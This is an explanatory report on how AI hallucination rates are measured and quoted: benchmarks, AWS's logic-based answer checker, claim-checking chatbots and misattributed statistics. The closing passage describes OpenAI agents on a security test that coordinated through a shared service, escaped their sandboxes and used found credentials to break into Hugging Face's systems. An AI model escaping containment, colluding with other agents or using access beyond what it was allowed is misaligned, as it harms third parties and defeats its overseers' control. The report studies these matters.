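| European Broadcasting Union and BBC | Answer questions about the news | Errors of fact, sourcing, context or opinion |

The **AA-Omniscience** benchmark, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, defines its hallucination rate unusually, as the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. *Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, lists rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. It concludes from these that GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more" than GLM-5.2.

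That conclusion does not follow. Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 26 wrong and declines 4, while another gets 20 right, gets 22 wrong and declines 58. Their rates are 87% and 28%, but the models gave almost the same number of wrong answers. The rate measures how a model behaves when it lacks the answer. This is useful, but a user also cares how often the model lacks the answer.

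By November 2026 the best rate was far lower. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports 4.2% for Google's new model, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reports a score of 54 on the benchmark's main scale, which runs from −100 to +100 and subtracts wrong answers from right ones. If both figures come from the same run and there were no partly right answers, the model got about 56 questions in 100 right and 2 wrong, and declined the other 42. A model with the same 56 right answers and GPT-5.5's rate of 86% would have got 38 wrong. This is a large improvement and shows that a model can have broad knowledge without guessing often, although Carbon left about two in five of these hard questions unanswered.

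SimpleQA Verified and FACTS both come from Google, which also makes some of the models they rank. SimpleQA Verified is a corrected set of 1,000 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA. Its score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempts that are correct. Model A above would score 60 and model B 68, a much smaller gap than the difference in their wrong answers. FACTS averages scores on four kinds of task, so a model that recalls facts poorly can make up for it by searching well.

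**Vectara's leaderboard.** Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, gives each model a document and asks for a summary. Any statement that is missing from the document counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. Because a model needs no knowledge of the world to do well, a low rate is good evidence about its summaries but weak evidence about its answers from memory. Rates also depend heavily on the documents. Rates of 1% or 2% were common on the old set, but several leading reasoning models had rates above 10% after Vectara moved to longer and harder documents in November 2025.

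For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, problems with sources in 31%, and major accuracy problems in 20%. The study is closer to ordinary use than the other four because it tested consumer products with web access and people judged the answers. Its 45% is much higher than most developers' figures mainly because it counts missing or misleading sources as well as false statements. The 20% is a fairer comparison, and it is close to the 20.6% that OpenAI measured for GPT-4o, though OpenAI used a different judge and different questions.

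The journalists collected the answers in May and June 2025, before GPT-5 was released, so the study does not test the reductions OpenAI reported later. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. A Gemini model now leads AA-Omniscience, but the two results are not directly comparable, because Google has released several generations of models since then and AA-Omniscience tests memory, not whether a product cites its sources properly.

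Most of these tests also use single questions. *HalluHard* (2026) uses conversations with several turns, in which a model can build on its earlier mistakes. Rates from different tests are not interchangeable, and a developer can usually find a test on which its newest model does well. A buyer would learn more from results on the test closest to the intended use, with right, wrong and declined answers reported separately.

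### Red teaming for factual error

Researchers have often chosen questions adversarially to measure factual error. For example, OpenAI built SimpleQA by collecting questions that GPT-4 got wrong. This keeps the test difficult but biases it against the model used to select the questions, as with the flagged cases above. Researchers have less often used such questions to reduce errors.

The clearest example is in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. OpenAI recreated situations in which its earlier reasoning models had made things up. It disabled the web browser or had it return error codes, removed images that a question referred to, and set coding tasks that lacked something essential. It rewarded the model for responding that it could not do the task. This follows the same cycle as automated red teaming, finding failures and training on them, but people chose the situations from known failures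 instead of finding them automatically.

OpenAI tested the result in several ways. It calls the failures "deception", but a confident description of a missing image is also a false statement. The figures for ordinary conversations come from OpenAI's launch announcement.

| Test | o3 failed | GPT-5 with reasoning failed | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts, with the image removed | 87% | 9% | 90% |
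| Browsing tasks with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Conversations representative of ChatGPT use | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |
| AbstentionBench, an outside set of unanswerable questions | 56% | 47% | 16% |

The reductions are largest where the test most resembles the training and smallest on AbstentionBench, which other researchers wrote. Similarly, GPT-Red's results showed that the model resisted unfamiliar attacks less well. OpenAI doesn't report results for a GPT-5 trained without these exercises, so the table can't show how much they contributed. Still, a fall from 87% to 9% on one specific failure is hard to explain by general progress, especially when the AbstentionBench results changed so little.

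A related approach checks the model for mistakes during training without searching for questions that provoke them. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that an all-or-nothing reward based on retrieved documents reduces hallucinations.

Publicity may work as an informal kind of red teaming. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises an analysis, reported by Nature in November 2026, of 50 widely cited quirks of language models. The researchers tried the prompts that had originally exposed each quirk on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after being described, and the newest models almost never attributed information to nonexistent academic sources.

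Developers may have fixed these failures deliberately, or newer models may just be better. It is hard to tell which, because the analysis reused the original prompts, which had been public for months or years and may have ended up in training data. New prompts of the same kind would be a proper held-out test. The analysis appeared in a blog post and was not peer reviewed. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, cautioned that made-up references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including old ones.

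## Automated checkers that verify an answer before it is shown

A developer can check each finished answer before the user sees it, without changing the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a checker called Automated Reasoning checks that does this. The launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), makes its main claim in the title but doesn't define accuracy or name a test. The accompanying notice, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), instead claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS was still using the figure in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

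### From a leave policy to a verdict

The product compares answers with a written policy. Suppose an employer grants parental leave to employees who have at least a year of service and have submitted form HR-101, and to nobody else.

1. A language model translates the policy document into variables and logical rules. The leave policy becomes a single rule:

```
getsLeave = (monthsOfService >= 12) and formSubmitted
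```

2. The employer can review the rules and test them on sample questions. This step is optional.
3. When a chatbot answers an employee, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables. They separate the premises, which are the facts stated, from the conclusion that the answer draws.
4. A solver, which is ordinary software for logic, searches for a case in which the rules and premises are true but the conclusion is false. If no such case exists, the conclusion follows.
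5. The checker returns a verdict and the rules behind it. It doesn't block anything itself, so the employer's software has to decide whether to show the answer, have the chatbot rewrite it or ask the employee for more information.

In the three main verdicts below, M stands for the rules, P for the premises and C for the conclusion, and ⊨ means "guarantees".

| The chatbot's answer | Verdict | Condition |
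|---|---|---|
| "You've worked here 18 months and sent in HR-101, so you qualify." | Valid | M and P ⊨ C |
| "You've worked here three months, and you qualify." | Invalid | M and P ⊨ not C |
| "You've worked here two years, so you qualify." | Satisfiable (undecided) | Neither |

The third answer is undecided because it doesn't mention the form. The checker has four other verdicts. "Impossible" means that the premises contradict the rules. The other three are for text that is ambiguous, unrelated to the policy or too complex to process.

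Translation is the weak step, so the product can have three language models translate each answer separately. The solver then tests whether the translations are logically equivalent. By default, all three must agree before the checker gives a definite verdict.

### A correct solver and a wrong translation

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, is the main research paper on the product and was written by its developers. It describes an error in translating Ryanair's refund policy into rules. The policy first refuses refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions, including one for passengers who were denied boarding. The translation turned the general statement and this exception into separate rules, one refusing the refund and the other granting it. When a test answer correctly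 said that a passenger denied boarding could have a refund, the checker returned "Impossible". The solver correctly detected that the two rules conflicted, but the translation had introduced the conflict.

That mistake blocked a correct answer, but a mistake in translating the answer can get a wrong one approved. Suppose the leave policy counts only time as an employee, and someone has worked for the company for 18 months, eight of them as a contractor. If the translation records 18 months of service, the solver will produce a valid proof that this person qualifies, even though they have only ten months of qualifying service.

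The translation can also leave out part of an answer, and a "Valid" verdict covers only the parts that the policy's variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The checker might approve the claim if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

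A checker needs some test of meaning as well as grammar, because a translation can be well formed and still mean the wrong thing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that translations into a language for planning problems were well formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. For a logic that describes events over time, over 90% were well formed and between 44% and 86% had the right meaning. Amazon uses a different, simpler kind of logic, so these are not error rates for its product.

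Agreement among three translators is such a test, but they can agree perfectly even when the policy rules lack an exception, because all three translate the answer into the vocabulary of the same rules. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests the rules themselves by translating each one into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. On two Texas legal codes, rules that failed this check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original meaning as rules that passed. The rules that passed had therefore drifted somewhat too, so agreement is evidence of a faithful translation but not proof.

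Testing the checker on sample answers won't expose every bad translation, since a wrong formula can happen to produce the right verdict. According to *LEANGUARD* (2026), *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) trains a model to detect these cases. The system then depends partly on a learned model's judgment, although its appeal was that it relied on proof.

### What the 99% measures

The launch material doesn't define its 99%, but the research paper has a figure that matches. An and colleagues call it soundness and define it as

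soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

The test of the checker used 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 policy documents, each run three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Nobody had reviewed the translated rules. The counts below are for the default setting, in which all three translations must agree.

| | Approved as valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (1,131) | 169 | 962 |
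| Other answers (558) | 10 | 548 |

The checker wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. But it approved only 14.9% of the correct answers and rejected the rest or left them undecided. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. The launch notice's "accuracy at detecting correct responses" would most naturally mean the 14.9% of correct answers that the checker approved.

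The checker's approvals are also less reliable than one might expect from the 99% figure. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 (5.6%) were wrong. That is still a large improvement, since 33% of all the answers in the test were wrong.

A checker can easily score well on soundness because the denominator includes every answer it declined to approve. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would score 99% if the chatbot were wrong 1% of the time. LINC, an older system in the same test, reached 99.9% while approving 6.6% of correct answers and failing to translate 696 of the 1,689 cases.

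An and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining raises a checker's soundness score, and also report recall, the share of correct answers approved. They chose soundness because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely a given request is to end in a wrong approval. That measure is reasonable for a bank worried about promising someone the wrong interest rate, but it doesn't show whether the checker can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is what most readers would take "verification accuracy" to mean.

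The result is fairly stable, since an earlier version of the paper, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), reported 99.2% soundness and 15.6% recall on a slightly smaller set. The soundness figure rests on only ten errors, though, and even if all 1,689 decisions were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 98.9% to 99.7%.

The test answers are a bigger limitation. Most of the wrong answers were made by mechanically altering correct ones, by removing a condition, reversing the claim or merging contradictory conditions. An and colleagues say these errors may not resemble the mistakes language models make in practice. The altered test set isn't public, so outsiders can't rerun the test. The paper lists uses of the product in education, finance and logistics, but it doesn't report error rates for them.

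**Reviewing the rules.** On the Ryanair policy, the unreviewed checker approved two of 18 wrong answers and 11 of 44 correct ones, for a soundness of 96.8%, below Amazon's target of 99%. After people spent several hours reviewing the rules, it approved none of the wrong answers and 20 of the correct ones, still fewer than half. Review clearly helped, but "100% soundness" on only 18 wrong answers is compatible with a checker that approves up to about 15% of wrong answers. Also, only about a third of the test cases were held out from the review.

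Repeated runs can also give different verdicts. The consultancy tecRacer, in *The cure?* (2025), set up the product for an imaginary company that insures against zombies and vampires. In one run, the product confirmed that basic insurance doesn't cover 51 zombies, and in another it marked the same answer as ambiguous. The test was small and informal, and the printed questions differ by one word ("hold" versus "held"), but a customer would hardly expect that to change the verdict.

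### Errors caught and answers withheld

Checkers reduce errors by withholding answers, but they also withhold some correct ones. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. The checker stops 40 of the wrong answers and 95 correct ones. Users see the remaining 865 answers, of which 10 are wrong, so the error rate they see falls from 5% to about 1.2%. A vendor could advertise a 77% lower error rate, but the system also withholds 13.5% of all answers, and about 70% of those are correct.

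The table below applies the same calculation to real checkers, using the rates that An and colleagues measured. It assumes that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and that the operator shows only approved answers. Two of the checkers are built from language models. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasons at length about whether the answer is right. In the other, SelfCheckGPT, a model answers the question several times and a second model looks for inconsistencies.

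| Checker | Wrong answers shown | Error rate among answers shown | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5% | 0 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 11 | 1.3% | 170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning at length | 4 | 0.8% | 473 |
| Automated Reasoning checks | 1 | 0.6% | 857 |

Amazon's checker lets the fewest wrong answers through. Compared with the Claude judge, it withholds nearly twice as many answers but barely lowers the error rate among the answers people see. Of the 857 answers it withholds, about 808 are correct. The figures for a real chatbot would depend on its own mistakes, which may be easier or harder to spot than the altered answers in the test.

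Which row is best depends on what happens to a withheld answer. If a trained employee reviews it, this takes up that person's time, which a mortgage lender may accept. If the customer just gets an apology, a checker that approves only one correct answer in seven makes the chatbot nearly useless. An operator could also block only the answers that the checker marks "Invalid" and let the undecided ones through. This would lose fewer correct answers and admit more wrong ones, but we can't calculate how many of each because the published counts combine all the verdicts other than "Valid".

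An and colleagues argue that a withheld answer isn't a failure, because the chatbot can use the checker's feedback to revise it. For example, if the feedback shows that leave depends on form HR-101, the chatbot can add that condition. Three rounds of revision raised the share of answers approved from 9% to 46% on reviewed policies from six businesses. On the main test set, which used unreviewed rules, ten rounds raised it only from 10.5% to 23.6%.

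These approvals come from the same checker that supplied the feedback. Two other automated checkers judged the revised answers on the main test set and rejected roughly 26% and 43% of those that Amazon's checker had approved. Both also reject many correct answers, so the true error rate is probably much lower. Revision still needs a test in which people mark the final answers. Revision also adds to the delay, and a single check already takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

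### Checking claims with a language model

Logic needs rules, but a language model can compare an answer with ordinary text. An influential early design checks each claim separately, so that one mistake doesn't cost the user the whole answer. Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *WikiChat*, built a chatbot that works in seven stages:

1. It writes a search query and retrieves passages from Wikipedia.
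2. It summarises the relevant parts.
3. Separately, a language model writes its own reply to the user.
4. The system splits that reply into individual claims.
5. It searches Wikipedia for evidence on each claim and keeps only the claims that the evidence supports.
6. It drafts a new reply from the surviving claims and the summary.
7. It criticises and revises the draft.

If nothing survives, the chatbot says that it isn't sure.

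The version built on GPT-4 got 97.3% of its claims right in simulated conversations. In conversations with people about recent events, it got 97.9% right, compared with about 43% for GPT-4 alone. That gap is large because the events happened after GPT-4's training and it had no way to look them up. On well-known topics, the advantage over GPT-4 alone was only 3.9 percentage points. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of checking claims from the benefit of retrieving documents, since GPT-4 alone did neither.

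Semnani and colleagues assume that Wikipedia is factual, so they count a claim as "right" if Wikipedia supports it. They used a language model to check claims inside the chatbot but paid people to grade the results, because they found that language models were worse than people at deciding whether a passage supports a claim.

Checkers built on language models still make mistakes, even though the models have improved a great deal since 2023. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) tested several checkers that used GPT-4.1 to decide whether an output had followed its instructions. Each had an error rate of around 10%, either in approving bad outputs or in rejecting good ones. GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number of words in a text instead of counting them. The paper's system, which combines GPT-4.1 with formal constraints, made far fewer errors. It wrongly rejected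 18 good outputs, 12 of them because GPT-4.1 misjudged a requirement about meaning, a kind of judgment the system still leaves to the model.

### When the checker makes the writer's mistakes

As with the layers in Anthropic's filters, a second check adds little if it fails on the same cases as the first. In the invented example above, suppose 30 of the 50 wrong answers come from a mistake the checker also makes. It approves all 30 and stops 80% of the other 20. Of the 889 answers users then see, 34 are wrong, an error rate of 3.8% instead of 1.2%.

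An and colleagues give an example of two models making the same mistake. A senior citizen with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter a park in the low season. The usual senior price is $35.75, so the chatbot says no. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. Using credits reduces the senior discount, but a senior who buys $15 worth pays $35.34 in total. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved the chatbot's answer, dismissing the credits because of the smaller discount. The solver found the cheaper combination because it searches for any case that would make the answer false.

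The developers of a rival method picked this example, so it can't show how often models share errors. Their revision experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 both revised and checked answers, gives somewhat better evidence. It approved 42% of the original answers, 94.6% after one revision and 99.8% after ten. It approved answers to all 14 questions that human annotators said the documents could not answer. When Amazon's checker supplied the feedback instead, it approved one of the 14.

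Shared errors may explain only part of this result. Ten rounds of feedback also give the writer ten chances to find wording that the checker accepts, much as repeated attempts help an attacker. Some of the 14 revised answers may also have admitted that the document didn't settle the question, and the checker would have been right to approve those. An experiment with the same number of revisions and a checker from a different developer would help separate these explanations.

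A checker can also miss errors when it relies on material written by the model it is checking. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) uses medical rules reviewed by clinicians to test whether the diagnoses in an automated radiology report follow from the findings in the same report. This catches unsupported diagnoses but also removes a modest share of correct ones. If the model reports a fracture that isn't on the scan and then diagnoses a fracture, the report still passes because the diagnosis matches the finding.

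### Answers with nothing to check against

Mathematics is the best case for formal checking. *Position* (2026) cites a system that solved 95% of a standard set of problems, with a proof-checking program certifying every step. It argues that the final check should always be formal, and that translation into logic can let such programs check more subjects. But people have usually already written the theory behind a mathematical problem in formal terms, whereas for a refund policy a model has to produce the formal rules as well as the answer. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of this kind of translation, still calls checking the meaning of the translated rules an open challenge.

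Many questions have no rules to translate. HKU SPACE's *build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), a post promoting Amazon's product, says that the method can't predict future events and isn't suitable for subjective decisions. The method could confirm that a loan meets a bank's written criteria, but not that the borrower will repay it. Checkers that compare claims with a reference text, like WikiChat's, have a similar limit. They can't confirm a true claim about last night's council meeting if nobody has written about it, so the chatbot has to drop the claim or show it unchecked.

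Even a written policy may be ambiguous. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who took the flight anyway. A translator can turn either reading into a precise rule, and the solver will apply that rule perfectly, but only the airline can say which reading it meant.

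## Where widely repeated hallucination percentages come from

AWS's 99% matches a figure in a paper that defines what it measures, but blogs and vendors' sites repeat other percentages without naming the study, task or model they came from.

### From shoulder surgery to law

In *How Retrieval Augmented Generation Actually Prevents Ai Hallucinations*, Delafosse writes that Stanford research found ChatGPT hallucinates 28.6% of legal citations. According to a notice on the article, a program called CoreProse generated it in 1 minute 32 seconds from ten verified sources, with "0 false citations". However, the article cites sources numbered 11 and 12.

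*RAG & AI Trust Statistics 2026* (Rathod, 2026) gives the same percentage but attributes it to a medical journal's study of GPT-4 and systematic reviews, which are papers that gather all the research on a question. Rathod is right about the source, which is *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, Descamps and colleagues, 2024).

The researchers took 11 systematic reviews about the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder. In July 2023 they asked three models to find randomised trials that met each review's criteria, then looked up every reference the models gave. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong.

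| Model | References given | Hallucinated | Also in the original review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 139 | 55 (39.6%) | 13 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 34 (28.6%) | 16 |
| Bard (Google) | 104 | 95 (91.3%) | 0 |

The 28.6% therefore represents 34 references about shoulders, from a model that is now more than three years old. Even if we treat the references as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 37%. Delafosse's version changes the subject and the university, and replaces GPT-4 with "ChatGPT", which in this study also covers GPT-3.5. It is unclear how the legal label arose, but such mistakes are easy to make with lists of statistics, and Rathod's table has the 28.6% directly above a row on legal queries.

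The percentage also depends on how a study defines a hallucination. Chelli and colleagues checked 84 real references for a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a paper, and only 17 had the right one. If a wrong DOI were enough to count as a hallucination, GPT-4's rate would be about 85%. Later studies still use different definitions. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* (2026) also counts a reference as hallucinated if two key details are wrong. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026) counts only references with no matching publication, and classes a real paper with the wrong author or year as "inaccurate".

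The rate also depends on the task. *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* cites an earlier study in which Walters and Wilder had the same two OpenAI models write literature reviews. GPT-4 made up 18% of its citations, and GPT-3.5 made up 55%. The problem persists in newer tools. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (2026), every chatbot tested except OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot, returned some invented citations.

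### The 89% and the 58%

Rathod also reports that retrieval brought an "89% performance improvement" over baseline models in clinical decision support. He attributes the figure to a study listed on PubMed, an index of medical papers, but doesn't explain what "performance" means. One of his tables lists "up to 89%" in a row about reducing hallucinations, which is a different claim.

An 89% improvement could mean any of the following:

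- Accuracy rises from 45% to 85%.
- Errors fall from 18% to 2%, although accuracy rises by only about a fifth.
- Judges prefer the new system's answer in 89 of 100 comparisons, perhaps by a small margin each time.

*Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review, cites a result of the third kind. In work by Sriram and colleagues, a retrieval system gave better responses than the baseline in 88.5% of cases. Rathod's 89% could be this result, rounded, but no evidence connects the two, and the 89% remains unconfirmed.

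Retrieval can reduce hallucinations by about 90% under favourable conditions. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026) compared the same models with and without access to a German surgical guideline. The hallucination rate fell from 42% to 4% with access. But the questions came from the guideline the system could search, and an automated judge graded the answers. Accuracy improved mainly in the weaker models.

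No single percentage can describe retrieval's effect in medicine. Another medical test, *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, covered antibiotics for preventing heart infections and found no statistically significant gain from retrieval. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, which describes the same work, retrieval lowered the accuracy of two of three models and left the third about the same.

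Kumar, in *RAG Hallucination Reduction Techniques*, writes that 58% of AI-generated content contains factual inaccuracies, and credits the 2023 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the field. That attribution is also unconfirmed. Whatever its source, the claim is too broad, because tests cover particular models and questions, not a representative sample of everything AI systems write.

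*Do legal AI tools that use RAG still hallucinate?*, a post by the law firm Fenwick, cites a possible origin of the number. In this earlier work, Stanford researchers found hallucination rates of 58% to 82% on legal queries. If that is the source, someone applied the lowest rate for one difficult subject to all AI writing. But this is a guess, because only the number and the university match.

### A clinical rate that nobody can recheck

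Healthcare vendors often quote a hallucination rate of 5.8%. Metavert's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Healthcare* describes this as a level that "begins to approach clinical acceptability". The figure comes from *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Variants for Clinical Decision Support*, by Wołk (2025), who tested 12 retrieval systems, all using the same small model, Llama-7B, on 250 patient cases.

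Wołk defined the hallucination rate as the share of factual claims that could not be traced to any retrieved passage. The system that reached 5.8% works in three steps:

1. It writes an answer with citations.
2. It lists the claims that lack a citation.
3. It rewrites the answer using only the cited passages.

The system therefore removes the same kind of unsupported claim that the measure counts. This is useful, but a claim copied faithfully from a passage about the wrong disease would still pass. The 5.8% rate is also per claim. If each answer makes ten claims, and each claim independently has that chance of being unsupported, about 45% of answers will contain at least one unsupported claim, which would be hard to call clinically acceptable.

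The other 11 systems had rates between 10.5% and 20.1%. All 12 used retrieval, so the experiment can compare types of retrieval but can't show how much retrieval itself reduces hallucinations. Rathod nevertheless lists the 5.8% under a heading about that reduction. His table gives a different result for the same type of system, a fall from 8% to 0%. Those numbers appear to come from work by Wada and colleagues, which *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* also describes. They compared one model with and without retrieval on questions about the contrast agents used in medical scans, and found no hallucinated answers with retrieval. Rathod gives the sample as 100 synthetic consultations. Zero failures in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%.

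Wołk acknowledges that a confidentiality agreement covers the data and that he no longer has access to the test environment. As a result, no one can repeat the tests that produced the 5.8% figure.

### The 96% Stanford study

Another common claim is that a 2024 Stanford study found that combining retrieval, human-feedback training and guardrails reduces hallucinations by 96%. (Human-feedback training uses people's ratings of a model's answers to improve the model.) A limited search found neither the study nor the page where the claim first appeared. The study may exist, but without a title or authors to identify it, the figure is unsupported.

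The search found WikiChat, a Stanford chatbot that checks its claims against Wikipedia, and its results happen to give the same percentage. On recent topics, Semnani and colleagues measured an error rate of 2.1% for WikiChat and 57.1% for GPT-4 alone, a relative reduction of 96%.

This may be a coincidence. The WikiChat paper dates from 2023, and its comparison did not test human-feedback training. If someone did derive the 96% from WikiChat, they left out that the reduction was so large because the topics were too recent for GPT-4 to know about.

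### Testing two measures separately and together

Even a genuine 96% would not show how much each measure contributed. Separating the effects of two measures requires testing four versions of the system, with neither measure, with each one alone, and with both. The following example is invented.

| Version | Wrong answers | Reduction from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 20% | – |
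| Retrieval only | 10% | 50% |
| Filter only | 12% | 40% |
| Both | 9% | 55% |

Retrieval leaves half of the errors and the filter leaves 60% of them. If the two worked independently, together they would leave

20% × 0.5 × 0.6 = 6%

of answers wrong, a reduction of 70%. The measured reduction is 55%, because the filter mostly catches errors that retrieval has already prevented. On its own the filter removes 8 percentage points of error, but it removes only 1 once retrieval is in place. A vendor that tested only the first and last versions could truthfully advertise a 55% reduction and sell the filter to customers who would gain almost nothing from it.

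Reliably detecting a drop as small as 10% to 9% takes about 13,500 answers from each version, or fewer if every version answers the same questions. The number of versions also doubles with each added measure, so testing the three measures in the Stanford claim would take eight. The starting point would be a model without human-feedback training, which few customers use, so a 96% reduction from it would exaggerate what a buyer could expect.

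*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (2026) used the four-version design to test retrieval and fine-tuning (further training on specialised material). The average hallucination score was 2.3 with neither, 1.3 with fine-tuning, 1.4 with retrieval and 1.2 with both. Each method clearly helped, but the combination was not significantly better than either alone. These scores are ratings, not error rates, so multiplying them would be meaningless. If the scale starts at 1, the combination also had little room to improve on either method alone.

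The study also compared its automated judge with a clinician. Their scores correlated at 0.90 for the version with neither measure but only 0.73 for the fine-tuned version, so the judge was less reliable on some of the versions whose improvement it was supposed to assess.

*Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* (2026) combined ordinary retrieval with a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The combined system was 96.8% accurate, compared with 94.8% for retrieval alone and 56.0% for the graph alone. The 2-point gain over retrieval alone came from five questions and was not statistically significant. The combined system fell back on ordinary retrieval for 44.8% of its answers. The paper concludes that its result describes the complete system and does not isolate a benefit from the graph.

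Red teaming combined with added layers needs the same test. The four versions would be the original model, the model retrained on attacks, the original model with filters, and the retrained model with filters. Neither OpenAI's GPT-Red results nor Anthropic's filter results cover all four. OpenAI tested without the filters and published no results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Anthropic added its layers in a fixed order, so its table has no figure for filters around a model without safety training. Attackers would also need the same budget to adapt to each version.

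### What a vendor has to publish

To check a percentage, an outsider first needs the counts behind it. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* (2026) is a good example of how to report them. Two reviewers checked 432 answers about heart failure against a published guideline, and the paper reports how often they agreed. DeepSeek hallucinated in 6 of 108 answers and ChatGPT in 8 of 108. The difference is two answers, which a marketing department could describe as 25% fewer hallucinations.

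The baseline has to be the same model answering the same questions without the product. Comparing the product with last year's model would also count a year of general progress as the product's effect. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use* comes close to the right comparison, reporting that ChatGPT hallucinated in 15 of 39 answers without retrieval and 5 of 52 with it, a relative reduction of 75%. The unequal totals show that the two groups of questions were not identical. In four of the five failures with retrieval, the documents supplied did not contain the answer. That detail would help a hospital more than the 75% figure, because it suggests adding the missing documents.

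Vendors also need to describe the prompts and the test conditions. In *RAG in clinical practice*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran the same query through a clinical retrieval system 100 times. The system hallucinated 5% of the time at the start of a conversation and 40% after ten earlier exchanges. Because they tested only one query, this is weak evidence of how often the system fails in general. But a vendor could honestly publish the 5% figure even though customers who hold long conversations might see a rate closer to 40%.

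Vendors can reasonably object to publishing every prompt, since customers' questions may be confidential and developers could train on a public test. They could instead publish a random sample and let an independent evaluator run the rest. They should still disclose the exact version and settings, who or what judged the answers, the written criteria, and the judge's error rates for both the old and new versions.

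An "up to" figure reports only the best result. Suppose a vendor tries a useless product on ten customers' chatbots, checking 100 answers from each before and after, and the true error rate stays at 10%. By chance alone, the best of the ten results will typically look like a reduction of 40% to 50%, so the vendor could advertise "up to 45% fewer errors". Publishing all ten results would show that errors rose about as often as they fell.

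## The agent incidents of 2026 and the measurement of rare severe failures

A few hundred answers are enough to estimate a hallucination rate of around 10%. Severe failures by agents are much rarer, and most of what the public knows about them comes from individual incidents. The best-documented incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

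### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. According to a technical report OpenAI published in August 2026, two models were involved. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access, but all of them could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. They left one another messages on this service and used flaws in it to reach the internet. They then used login details they found online to get into part of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

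OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

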